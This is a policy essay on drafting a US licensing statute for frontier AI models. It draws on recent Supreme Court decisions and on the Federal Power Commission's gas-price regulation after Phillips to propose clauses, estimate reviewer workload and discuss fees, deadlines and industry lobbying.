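The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court still hasn't settled what counts as major, or whether the doctrine is a strict rule or one aid to interpretation among several. But the doctrine is probably stronger than the vote count suggests. The principal dissent, by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and two others, argued for a foreign affairs exception rather than rejecting the doctrine. Six justices might still apply it in a dispute over a domestic AI license. An export order like the one against Anthropic would have a better chance of avoiding the doctrine, since Roberts rejected the foreign affairs exception for tariffs but left open whether it covers other powers.

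More important for a drafter, all six justices in the majority agreed that the emergency statute lists nine things the president may do and that taxing is not among them. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. If an AI agency wants developers to pay for its work, its statute should therefore expressly let it charge fees. The statute should also name the powers to refuse, suspend and revoke a license.

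Roberts found further evidence in the limits that Congress normally attaches to tariff powers. One statute caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, while others require an investigation first. The emergency statute contained no such limits, so he doubted that Congress had meant to grant the power. Limits can therefore help an agency in court, and the 21-day suspension clause drafted earlier includes one. Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergencies, so an emergency power over AI has to be as explicit as any other.

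His opinion quotes the government's claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support deals worth $15 trillion. If an agency head tells Congress that AI will transform the whole economy, a developer may quote the remark in a brief against the agency.

### Whether *Phillips* would come out the same way

The Court in *Phillips* made the FPC regulate the prices of a large industry, although the FPC denied having the power. If the judges had deferred to the agency, the FPC would probably have won, since even Justice Douglas thought the text could be read either way. *Loper Bright* returns to Justice Minton's view that the court decides what a statute means, but it allows judges to give weight to a reading that an agency adopted soon after the law passed and then kept. Phillips Petroleum could therefore rely more heavily on the FPC's 1940 ruling today, if it could show that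 the commission had been consistent.

The major questions doctrine fits *Phillips* badly. Roberts describes it as a response to governments that claimed "broad, expansive power on an uncertain statutory basis", but in *Phillips* the agency was refusing power and consumers wanted it to act. The company could reply that the doctrine concerns what Congress would leave to unclear words, so it shouldn't matter who relies on them. It could also cite *Brown & Williamson*, where the agency had likewise denied its own authority for years.

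The comparison fails on the statutory text, however, because Congress had expressly told the FPC to regulate the prices of interstate gas sales for resale. The FPC did not have to find a new power in an obscure phrase. A court today would probably still reach Minton's result. But without the rule that courts read exemptions narrowly, Justice Clark's dissent is stronger than it was in 1954, and different judges could easily adopt it.

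### Fines and juries

Many agencies used to impose fines through their own hearings. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the accused has a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees juries in the kinds of lawsuits that common-law courts traditionally heard. The Court considered a fine a typical remedy in those lawsuits because it punishes the wrongdoer instead of restoring what someone lost.

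An AI agency could argue that some of its cases are different. A false statement about a model's safety resembles old-fashioned fraud, but failure to file an incident report has no common-law equivalent, and the Court has allowed in-house hearings for some duties of this kind. Relying on this distinction would be risky, though, and a June 2026 decision offers a safer way.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered four phone companies to pay penalties for mishandling customers' location data, including $57 million from AT&T. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the orders did not bind anyone. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins at trial. The company can choose to have a jury, and the FCC's findings carry no weight at the trial.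 In the meantime, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings. FERC has a similar procedure for hydroelectric dams.

The rule against using an unpaid penalty in other proceedings is awkward for a licensing agency. A drafter might naturally require applicants to be "in good standing", with no penalties outstanding. A developer would then have to pay a disputed fine or risk losing its license, and a court could find that the fine was binding after all. The phone companies' argument that nobody wants to defy its main regulator did not persuade the Court, but it would be much stronger against an agency that can close the business. The statute should let the agency consider evidence of what the developer did, but not the existence of an unpaid penalty.

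This procedure also gives the Justice Department a veto, since its lawyers may decide not to sue. Congress can avoid that by letting the agency bring its own cases.

### Who controls the agency

The 2023 Senate framework called for an independent oversight body. A drafter would once have copied FERC, whose statute gives its five members fixed terms and lets the president remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) violates the Constitution. President Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. Roberts wrote that the Court was overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

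The holding covers only the FTC, but the reasoning is broader. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and his examples were writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. An AI licensing agency would do all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) includes FERC among the agencies whose removal protections now look precarious.

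On the same day, the Court ruled in favor of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service describes the ruling as upholding governors' protection from removal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. On either reading, it offers little help to an AI agency, because Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* linked the Federal Reserve's possible special status to the national banks of the early republic, and AI regulation has no such history.

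When the Supreme Court finds a removal clause invalid, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. A Congress that gives an agency sweeping powers because it is independent may therefore end up giving them to the president. This is a serious concern after a year in which the administration tried to exclude Anthropic from defense work. Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back.

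Congress can still write the agency's voting rules. Suppose an AI agency has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and needs four votes to waive a safety requirement or extend a suspension. The president could fire the two members from the other party, but the remaining three could then take neither step until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This protection is incomplete, because a member who fears dismissal may vote as the president wishes. The four-vote rule also slows the agency down, so the first 21 days of a suspension should need only the chair's signature.

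Applying the four-vote rule to ordinary licenses would be a mistake. FERC lacked a quorum for about six months in 2017 and could not approve major pipelines. If an AI agency lost its quorum, no developer could get a license for a new model. The statute could let senior staff grant routine applications while seats are empty.

Congress could also separate testing from licensing. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing. A testing institute that examined models and reported to Congress might therefore keep protected leaders. The licensing agency could use its reports, but if a failed test automatically blocked a license, a court might well decide that the institute was executing the law too.

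### Who may challenge a license

In 2021 the NRC licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas objected in comments on the environmental review. Fasken, a local landowner and oil producer, asked to join the NRC's proceeding as a party, but the commission refused. Both then challenged the license, and a federal appeals court struck it down. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), without deciding whether the license was lawful. The statute lets only a "party" to the proceeding seek review, and commenting or unsuccessfully asking to join doesn't make someone a party. Fasken could challenge the commission's refusal to admit it, but it had already done so and lost.

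Two days later the Court reached the opposite result under the Tobacco Control Act, which allows "any person adversely affected" to challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize a product. The Court held in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* that the phrase covers shops that would have sold the product.

Copying the nuclear wording lets the agency influence who can take it to court, because only parties to its proceedings can seek review and it decides whom to admit as a party. The Natural Gas Act also limits review to parties, and Wisconsin could bring the *Phillips* case only because it had been one. The tobacco wording lets more people seek review, including competitors who would like to delay a rival's model.

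The Constitution requires anyone who sues in federal court to show a concrete injury, and the statute's wording can't remove that requirement. A developer that loses a license can easily show one, but a citizen who fears that a licensed model will cause a catastrophe probably can't, because the danger is uncertain and everyone shares it. The agency will therefore face more lawsuits for refusing licenses than for granting them, which may make it too lenient. A state with a specific injury, such as an attack on its hospitals through a licensed model, would have a better case, so the statute should at least guarantee states the right to become parties.

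Developers also have a right to fair procedure before the government takes away something they are entitled to. Mark and Scher expect few problems here but advise legislators to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A qualified applicant has a strong claim to a license if the agency "shall" grant one to anyone who meets the published standards, and a much weaker claim if the agency "may" grant one. In either case, a developer that already holds a license would still have a right to fair procedure before losing it.

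### The First Amendment objection

A developer that fails to get a license would probably also argue that the requirement violates freedom of speech:

1. A model and its output are speech, or at least a tool for producing speech.
2. A license requirement stops that speech before it happens, so it is a prior restraint.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.
4. The danger from frontier models is not certain or immediate enough to overcome the presumption.

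The best-known precedent for the first premise concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Federal law treated encryption as a weapon and required a license to export it. A district court accepted that his source code was speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, but stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion isn't binding.

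Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write but not a model's weights, which people can't read. They also think it protects what people write with a model's help, though the model has no rights of its own. Protection for users' writing helps the developer more than Mark and Scher allow. Paper and ink aren't speech either, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech in a case against Character.AI, but this was one trial judge's early ruling.

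The usual reply to the second premise is that a license regulates conduct. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted the government's aim of keeping Americans' data from China, an aim unrelated to what anyone said on the app. A rule that developers must encrypt model files and screen their staff has a similar justification.

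The reply works less well for tests of what a model can do. If the agency refuses a license because a model explains how to make a nerve agent, it is judging the model partly by its words. The government would answer that it objects to the weapon, not to any opinion. That answer is probably good enough for nerve agents, but would be far weaker if the agency refused a license because a model was "manipulative" or spread "misinformation".

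On the third premise, Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A law that made AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A license to release a model would be an administrative restraint, which they expect courts to allow if the procedure is fair. The leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short fixed period and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case. The judge then had to rule promptly. The Court has since relaxed these rules for some permits that don't depend on content. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case objected to the lack of safeguards like those in *Freedman*.

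If judges applied *Freedman* in full, licensing would lose much of its appeal, because one of its main advantages is making developers prove their models are safe. A compromise would require the developer to supply the evidence and the agency to defend any refusal in court. The clause on open-weight models drafted earlier would also be vulnerable to challenge, because it leaves the developer waiting if the agency misses its deadline.

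That clause is already the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because publishing files for anyone to read is closer to traditional speech than selling access to a model on a company's servers. The Harvard Law Review traces export law's exception for published software to First Amendment values. Courts would probably uphold a license for models on company servers if its standards were clear and neutral. They might also uphold a license to publish weights, but that is less certain. A licensing statute should not restrict research papers. The fourth premise is strongest against a ban on them, because the evidence about catastrophic risk is still too thin to pass the test for a classic prior restraint.

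### Clauses for each test

These clauses would supplement the ones drafted in earlier sections. The time limits and the maximum fine are only examples.

| Test | Leading case | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | *Loper Bright* | The agency shall define "discarded run" and "equally capable model" by rule. It may not change the definitions in this Act. |
| Major questions | *Brown & Williamson*, *West Virginia* | The agency may grant, refuse, suspend and revoke licenses for frontier models, and may charge fees that cover its costs. It may not set prices or ban frontier models as a class. |
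| Fines | *Jarkesy*, *AT&T* | The agency may propose a fine of up to $50 million. The developer owes nothing until the agency proves the violation in a federal court, before a jury if either side asks for one. The agency may not hold an unpaid fine against the developer, but may consider evidence of its conduct. |
| Control of the agency | *Slaughter* | The agency has five members, no more than three from one party. Four must agree to waive a safety requirement or to extend a suspension beyond 21 days. Senior staff may grant routine licenses when seats are vacant. |
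| Right to sue | *NRC v. Texas* | Any state may join a licensing proceeding as a party. Any person whom a decision harms may challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. |
| Speech | *Freedman* | The agency shall grant a license to any developer that meets its published standards. It shall decide within 90 days and may not consider the opinions a model expresses. If it refuses or misses the deadline, it must ask a court within 10 days to uphold the restriction, and must prove its case there. This Act does not restrict the publication of research papers. |

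## Matching the agency's workload to its staff

The clauses in the last table give the agency 90 days to decide each application. Whether it can meet that deadline depends on how many applications arrive and how many people it has to read them. The FPC had no chance to plan for this. In 1954 the *Phillips* decision suddenly made it responsible for the prices of thousands of gas producers. Landis (1960), in *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect*, records that a request for an extra $300,000 to deal with the new work shrank to $100,000. (James Landis, a former chairman of the SEC, was reviewing the federal agencies for John F. Kennedy.)

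### The backlog after *Phillips*

At first the FPC treated each producer like a pipeline company and tried to calculate a fair price from its costs. Producers could file for price increases, and the FPC could suspend each one for up to five months. After that the producer could charge the new price, but had to refund whatever the FPC later found excessive. Many producers filed for another increase before the FPC had ruled on the last one.

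In September 1960 the FPC counted 3,372 independent producers, with 11,091 rate schedules and 33,231 supplements to them. It had 3,278 price increases awaiting hearings and decisions. The commission did not expect to be up to date until 2043, even if it immediately tripled its staff with equally competent employees. Justice John Marshall Harlan quoted these figures and the forecast in the Supreme Court's *Permian Basin Area Rate Cases* (1968).

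The investigation of Phillips shows how long one case could take, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Wisconsin et al. v. Federal Power Commission et al* (1963). Hearings began in June 1956 and ran for almost 18 months. An FPC hearing examiner issued a decision of more than 200 pages in April 1959, and the commissioners ruled in September 1960. By then the evidence, which came mainly from 1954, was too old to show what Phillips should charge in future, so the FPC closed the investigation without setting a price.

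The work was difficult partly because many wells produce both oil and gas, and no accounting method can prove how much of the drilling cost belongs to the gas. Phillips assigned 62 percent to the gas, the FPC 33 percent and Wisconsin's experts 21 percent. According to Justice Clark's dissent in the 1963 case, each percentage point was worth more than half a million dollars.

### Working out a backlog

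Landis's figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the problem. The FPC had 2,313 producer rate cases pending in July 1960, and its existing staff would have needed 13 years to clear them. That is about 178 decisions a year. It expected another 6,500 cases during those 13 years, or 500 a year. The general formula is:

years to clear = cases pending ÷ (cases decided per year − cases filed per year)

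If the agency decides fewer cases than it receives, the backlog never clears. The table assumes that filings stay at 500 a year and that decisions rise in proportion to staff.

| FPC staff | Decisions per year | Change in backlog per year | Years to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 178 | +322 | Never |
| Tripled | 534 | −34 | 68 |
| Quadrupled | 712 | −212 | 11 |
| Quintupled | 890 | −390 | 6 |

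The FPC estimated 82½ years for a tripled staff, rather than 68. A difference of only about six decisions a year accounts for the gap. When an agency is barely keeping up with new cases, a slight change in its speed can move the date it clears its backlog by more than a decade. The next increase in staff also helps far more than the previous one did. If a legislature funds an agency only well enough to match its incoming work, the old cases will remain almost indefinitely.

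Landis thought the FPC's problems went beyond a shortage of staff. He called it the outstanding example in the federal government of "the breakdown of the administrative process", and much of his evidence concerned work it could have avoided. Producers had to apply separately for permission to sell gas from newly acquired leases to a pipeline they already supplied, though the FPC had never ultimately refused such a request. In 1942 Congress had granted the FPC's request for the power to approve expansions within a whole service area at once, but in 18 years the FPC had never used it.

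The agency had also been waiting for Congress to exempt the producers from its regulation. Congress passed bills to do so, but presidents vetoed them, and the cases kept accumulating.

The most obvious way to reduce the workload was to stop examining small producers. The 4,191 producers that each sold less than 2 billion cubic feet of gas in 1953 accounted for only 9.26 percent of the interstate total. Landis wanted to exempt them, and Clark repeated the suggestion in 1963, when 20 producers controlled more than half of the interstate supply. The FPC eventually tried something similar, but *FPC v. Texaco* limited how far it could go without a change in the law.

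### One price for a whole region

In 1960, the FPC decided to solve this by setting maximum prices for each producing region instead of each company. It estimated that a case covering the Permian Basin, in west Texas and southeastern New Mexico, would take about as long as reopening the Phillips investigation, which would have settled only one company's prices. The Permian case covered roughly 10 percent of all producers' interstate sales. In *Wisconsin*, the Court voted five to four to let the FPC drop the Phillips investigation, reasoning that judges should not tell an agency how to allocate its staff unless the agency's plan was almost bound to fail.

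The Permian case had 384 parties, including 336 gas producers, and a transcript of more than 30,000 pages. Hearings lasted from October 1961 to September 1963. In August 1965 the FPC set two ceilings for Texas gas. Gas-well gas newly committed to the interstate market could sell for up to 16.5 cents per thousand cubic feet, and all other gas for up to 14.5 cents. The commission reasoned that a higher price could encourage companies to look for new gas wells but would have little effect on gas they had already committed or gas that came up with oil. For the new gas, the producers had proposed 23.24 cents and the distributors 15.39.

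Clark had predicted that a producer with unusually high costs would lose money at the average price and demand its own hearing, while a producer with low costs would get a windfall. The FPC promised special relief in hardship cases but said it would rarely grant it. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the whole scheme, nearly eight years after the case began. That case and four other regional cases then pending would cover about 90 percent of the sales under the FPC's jurisdiction, so five proceedings would handle most of what would otherwise have taken several thousand.

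They were still slow. The southern Louisiana case began in 1961 and produced its first decision in 1968, as a lawyer for Mobil later told the Supreme Court. That region supplied about a third of the country's interstate gas.

### The gas shortages

By the early 1970s interstate pipelines could not buy enough gas for their customers. The FPC allowed emergency sales at unregulated prices and offered producers a way to charge more on long-term contracts, according to *Need for Improving the Regulation of the Natural Gas Industry*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. In the cold winter of 1976–77 the shortage closed factories and schools in several states.

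Many economists blamed the price ceilings. In 1973 Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, and the economist Paul MacAvoy published an influential statistical study of how gas discoveries respond to price. They concluded that higher prices in the 1960s would have given pipelines substantially more gas. The ceilings applied only to interstate sales. A Texas producer could sell to a Texas factory at any price the factory would pay, so much of the new gas stayed in the producing states.

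Others accused producers of hiding reserves or holding gas back until Congress raised the price. If producers did this, it was because they expected a higher price, so regulation would still be partly to blame. American oil drilling had also declined since the mid-1950s, which reduced discoveries of the gas that comes up with oil. This explanation depends less on regulation. The FPC found in the Permian case that the supply of such gas hardly responds to price, which suggests that higher ceilings would not have reversed this part of the fall in gas discoveries. Demand also grew, because clean-air rules and the oil price rise of 1973–74 made gas more attractive. But in an uncontrolled market, growing demand would have raised the price until some customers used less. The ceilings probably didn't cause the whole fall in discoveries, but they are the best explanation for why the fall led to a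 shortage.

Slow procedure made the price ceilings worse. The FPC calculated the Permian price for new gas from 1960 national costs and barred producers from filing for a higher price until January 1968. A faster agency could have used newer figures, though it might still have set the price too low.

The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 extended price control to sales within a state, allowed higher prices for new gas and scheduled much of that gas for decontrol in 1985. Until then, it divided gas into more than 20 price categories, and officials had to decide which applied to each well. GAO's *Additional Management Improvements Are Needed to Speed Case Processing* reports that FERC, which had just replaced the FPC, had more than 15,000 gas, electricity and oil pipeline cases pending at the end of fiscal year 1979, some of them over 17 years old. Better management helped reduce delays. GAO's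 *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Has Expedited Case Processing; Additional Improvements Needed* reports that the number of cases waiting longer than FERC considered reasonable fell from about 3,600 in 1978 to about 2,000 in 1982.

Neither hiring nor better procedure had enabled the FPC to finish the job that *Phillips* gave it. Congress eliminated the job with a 1989 law that ended the last controls on producers' prices by January 1, 1993, almost 39 years after the decision.

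### Who would review the models

An AI agency would deal with far fewer companies (Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten at the American frontier), but the number of companies is a poor guide to the amount of work. The price increases pending in 1960 came from only 570 producers, an average of almost six each. A developer that releases a new model or a major update every few weeks could easily file as often, and its applications would raise questions at least as hard as how to divide a well's costs between oil and gas.

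CAISI is the nearest thing the United States has to a review staff. It began as the AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. In 2023 the British government gave its own institute, now called the AI Security Institute, an initial £100 million, which was not an annual budget. By the end of 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models in about two years.

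CAISI's published record is shorter. In late 2024, under its old name, it worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone could download. The following June it tested Fable 5's new safeguards.

CAISI may have grown a good deal since 2024, but this work is easier than licensing. The developers either cooperated or had already published their models. CAISI didn't have to decide on each model by a fixed date, and no rejected applicant could challenge its methods in court. The British figure of about 15 models a year therefore gives reason to doubt that a new American office could decide 40 applications in its first year, although the British staff also do research that a licensing office might not need.

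### An invented licensing office

Suppose eight developers each file five applications a year, 40 in all, and the office has 60 technical reviewers. Each reviewer spends 26 weeks a year on applications and the rest on rules, incidents, inspections and lawsuits, which gives the office 1,560 reviewer-weeks. A full review takes six people ten weeks, or 60 reviewer-weeks, so the office can decide 26 of the 40 applications each year.

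The agency's backlog grows by 14 applications a year. The agency decides about six applications every 90 days, so it can meet the 90-day deadline only if no more than about six are waiting. If it started with no backlog, it would exceed that limit within six months.

The office would start with a backlog, however. If developers already have 24 models in use that all need licenses when the law takes effect, the office has 11 months of work before it opens the first application for a new model. The FPC was in the same position after *Phillips*. Doubling the reviewers would allow 52 decisions a year and clear the backlog of 24 in two years, assuming the office could find another 60 qualified people.

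The speech clause in the last table also adds work, because the agency has to ask a court to uphold the restriction if it misses a deadline. Fourteen such cases a year, at 20 reviewer-weeks each, would take 280 reviewer-weeks. The office would then decide four or five fewer applications, miss more deadlines and go to court more often.

Under a fixed computing threshold, the workload would grow every year. The forecast mentioned earlier is for 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and full reviews of that many would take this office about two to six years.

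### Shorter reviews

The regional gas prices worked, as far as they did, because the FPC stopped deciding the same question separately for each company. An AI agency should likewise set its tests and security standards once, by rule, so that reviewers only have to check whether each model and company meets them. But it can't copy the FPC's use of averages, because licensing is meant to catch models that are much more dangerous than average. A gas producer whose costs were far from the average gained or lost some money.

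Many updates change little, and a review could concentrate on the changes. If 25 of the 40 applications were for minor updates that took 12 reviewer-weeks each, the office would need 1,200 reviewer-weeks for new applications and would have 360 to spare. It could use the spare time to give the 24 existing models the same short review in about ten months. Developers might describe every update as minor, so the agency should also pick some of these updates at random for a full review.

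Landis's complaint about the lease applications suggests a check that any agency could run each year. If it has never refused a certain type of application, it should ask whether a notice would be enough. The review could still be useful, since the possibility of refusal may have made applicants careful, but the agency should have to explain why it needs to keep reading these applications.

Landis also warned that adding staff doesn't help if the agency's heads must decide every case themselves. The clause drafted earlier lets senior staff grant routine licenses when commission seats are vacant, and it should let them do so when the commission is full as well.

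### Private evaluators and private regulators

The agency could also let private evaluators do the testing. In the example, it might spend 10 reviewer-weeks checking each evaluator's report and fully review eight of the 40 models itself.

| Method | Reviewer-weeks needed per year | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every application | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Short reviews of 25 minor updates | 1,200 | 1,560 |
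| Private tests, with agency checks | 880 | 1,560 |

Private evaluators can pay more than the civil service and can specialize, in biology for example. But only a limited number of people can test a frontier model well, and the developers want to hire them too. If the evaluators are short of staff, applicants wait for them instead of for the agency.

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient when the developer it evaluates also chooses and pays it. The FAA went even further in aviation, letting Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of such delegation in 2020. An AI agency should assign the evaluator itself, collect the fee from the developer and pass it on. Bills that rely on evaluators differ in how closely they follow this arrangement.

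Dean Ball, who co-wrote the company-based approach described earlier, went further in his own 2025 proposal. The government would authorize private regulators to write standards as well as check compliance. Developers could choose to join one, and those it certified would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. The government would oversee a few private regulators instead of dozens of models, and the regulators could change their standards without waiting for a federal rule.

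This would help with the workload, but the scheme is voluntary, so it isn't licensing. Congress could make it compulsory, but developers could then choose the most lenient regulator. The government could withdraw a bad regulator's authorization. But if that regulator supervised four of the eight developers, all four would lose their certificates, including any that had done nothing wrong, so officials would hesitate to act. The lawsuit protection would also weaken the courts as a second check when the first had failed. Private regulators would be safer if the agency set minimum standards, kept the final decision on each license and could quickly move a developer to another regulator.

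### Fees

If the agency charges fees, its income rises with its workload, so it doesn't depend on Congress noticing a surge in applications. FERC and the NRC already recover nearly all of their budgets from the companies they regulate. If the hypothetical office cost $30 million a year, it would have to charge $750,000 for each of the 40 applications. That fee is less than a thousandth of the research budget at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would start regulating a company.

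The statute has to let the agency spend its fees directly, because an agency normally can't spend more than Congress allows, however much it collects. The agency should also charge for the work it does regardless of the result, or it would earn more by approving applications.

### When the deadline passes

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Approval by default protects applicants from a slow or hostile agency. The Natural Gas Act had a similar rule, under which a suspended price increase took effect after five months. Refunds were supposed to protect consumers in the meantime. By 1960, according to Landis, about $500 million was tied up in this way, and he doubted that some of it would ever reach the customers who had paid it. Clark thought that repaying such sums would bankrupt the average producer, so the FPC would end up forgiving part of the debt. Default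 approval of an AI license could lead to a catastrophe, which can't be reversed with a refund. Applicants who knew that a missed deadline meant approval would also have a reason to slow the agency down with paperwork.

Deadlines can also lead to careless approvals. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the drug comparison discussed earlier, and two colleagues found that medicines the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but the risk is plausible for any overworked reviewer.

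Refusal by default has the opposite fault, because the agency loses nothing by waiting, as the AEC did with its practical-value finding. A small developer may run out of money before the agency decides. Refusal by default is also more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than approval by default.

The better default depends on whether the agency can undo the release, which is possible for a model on the developer's own servers but not for published files. These clauses use that difference:

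> (a) The agency shall charge each applicant the cost of its review, whatever the result, and may spend the money without an annual appropriation.
>
> (b) Agency staff may license an update to a licensed model after a short review. The agency shall give one in ten updates, chosen at random, a full review.
>
> (c) If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may offer the model from its own servers to up to 1,000 business customers until the agency decides. This does not apply to a model that has failed a published test. The developer may not give customers the model's files.
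>
> (d) A developer may keep using and selling a model that was on the market when this Act took effect. The agency shall review these models within two years and may suspend any of them in the meantime.

In the example, the random full reviews in (b) would take about 120 extra reviewer-weeks a year, which the office's staff could handle. For models on a company's own servers, subsection (c) would replace the speech clause's rule on missed deadlines, so the office would no longer have to go to court over each one. If a developer wanted to publish its files, that clause would still protect it, and the agency would still have to go to court. The limit of 1,000 customers is arbitrary, but it should be low enough that a developer would rather have a decision than a delay. The limit doesn't remove the danger, since one customer could be working for a foreign intelligence service. A legislature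 that considers this risk too great would have to pay for more reviewers instead.

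## Dealing with lobbying for exemptions

From the late 1940s, gas producers campaigned to escape federal price regulation. They tried to change the law, the membership of the Federal Power Commission (FPC), and the FPC's view of its own powers. AI developers facing a licensing requirement would have the same options, so anyone drafting a licensing law needs to know how the producers used each one and why they failed for so long.

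### The rejection of Leland Olds

In June 1947 the Supreme Court's *Interstate* decision let the FPC regulate one company's sales in the gas field. Independent producers feared they would be next. Members of Congress introduced bills to exempt them, and the FPC tried to calm the industry with Order 139, a promise not to regulate them. Scanlan (1948) criticized that promise in *Administrative Abnegation in the Face of Congressional Coercion* as giving up authority under pressure from Congress.

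Leland Olds had been an FPC commissioner since 1939. In 1940 he joined the ruling that the FPC had no power over an independent producer, but by 1949 he was the best-known defender of regulating such producers. President Truman nominated him for a third term that year, while Congress was considering a new exemption bill. *The Senatorial Rejection of Leland Olds* (Harris, 1951) quotes the Kansas City Times, a Republican newspaper, which saw the opposition to Olds as "a drive to get at the Power Commission one way or the other".

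Olds's opponents talked more about communism than about gas prices. A Houston lawyer called him "a traitor to our country, a crackpot and a jackass". Representative John Lyle of Texas produced articles from Olds's years as a labor journalist in the 1920s. One, from the communist Daily Worker, urged readers to enroll in communist classes. Olds denied writing it and blamed a misplaced byline. Senator Lyndon Johnson of Texas asked whether Olds had once shared a platform with Earl Browder, who later led the American Communist Party, and then put a 1924 newspaper report of the meeting into the record.

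Senators had made similar charges in 1943 and 1944, but the Senate had still confirmed him for a second term. The difference this time was the dispute over gas. Harris also lists the hostile witnesses who had no direct connection with the industry, including a representative of the East Texas Chamber of Commerce, three people from colleges in Texas and Arkansas, and the chairman of Arkansas's oil and gas commission.

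Truman wrote to the committee's chairman that "We cannot allow great corporations to dominate the commissions" that regulate them, in a letter reproduced by the Truman Library (1949). The Senate rejected Olds by 53 votes to 15, after midnight on October 12. According to TIME's *He Wouldn't Take It Back*, Truman had hurt Olds's chances by pressuring reluctant Democrats. Fear of communism probably decided some of the votes, so the producers' influence doesn't explain all 53. But Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois said afterwards that nobody would have objected to Olds if he had supported the exemption.

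Other commissioners could learn from this. Eight years later, the Senate voted 50 to 25 to give the FPC's chairman, Jerome Kuykendall, a second term (Voteview, *85th Congress > Senate > Vote 91*). TIME reported that Kuykendall had told a House committee that the Supreme Court was wrong to make his agency regulate producers.

### The Kerr bill and the FPC's retreat

Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, whom TIME described as "a millionaire oil and gas producer", sponsored the exemption bill of 1949. It would have stopped the Federal Power Commission from regulating sales to interstate pipelines by producers not affiliated with the buyer. Opponents called it the biggest raid by special interests since Teapot Dome, the oil-lease scandal of the 1920s. Congress passed it in the spring of 1950.

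Truman vetoed the bill on April 15 with a message that made a mostly economic argument (Truman Library, 1950). He argued that a buyer of coal can switch to a cheaper mine, but a pipeline company has sunk its money into pipes that lead to one field. A relatively small number of producers also owned most of the reserves. He therefore saw "a clear possibility that competition will not be effective, at least in some cases". The producers predicted that regulation would discourage drilling. Truman replied that they were assuming the FPC would ignore the cost of dry holes, and called their worries "imaginary fears". He conceded that excessive prices were "few, if any, at the present time", and said he would accept reasonable amendments if experience showed a need.

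After Truman vetoed the act, the FPC withdrew its 1947 promise. But in 1951, about a year after the veto, it ruled in the Phillips case, with one commissioner dissenting, that it had no power over independent producers. Truman's own appointees had given the producers much the same result as the act he vetoed, and TIME wrote that Kerr and the oilmen had got what they wanted. The chairman by then was Mon Wallgren, whom Truman had appointed to Olds's seat and whom TIME called "an old Truman crony".

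The 1951 ruling lasted until the Supreme Court overturned it in the 1954 *Phillips* decision, and the Court could do so only because Wisconsin and three cities kept fighting the case.

### Senator Case's $2,500

After *Phillips* the producers went back to Congress. A new bill from two Arkansas Democrats, Representative Oren Harris and Senator William Fulbright, would have freed them from cost-based price regulation, but the FPC could still have asked whether a pipeline was paying more than a "reasonable market price". The producers gained another reason to lobby in April 1955, when the Supreme Court struck down minimum gas prices in Oklahoma and Kansas. TIME explained that producers had counted on state minimums to protect them if the FPC set prices too low.

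The House passed the bill by only 209 votes to 203. In the Senate, Douglas proposed to exempt small producers but keep regulating about 200 large ones. Senator John Pastore wanted the FPC to consider consumers' interests when it decided what a reasonable market price was. Both amendments failed, according to *’56 Gas Bill Backlashes on Democrats*, a Texas Observer article very hostile to Johnson, who by then led the Senate's Democrats.

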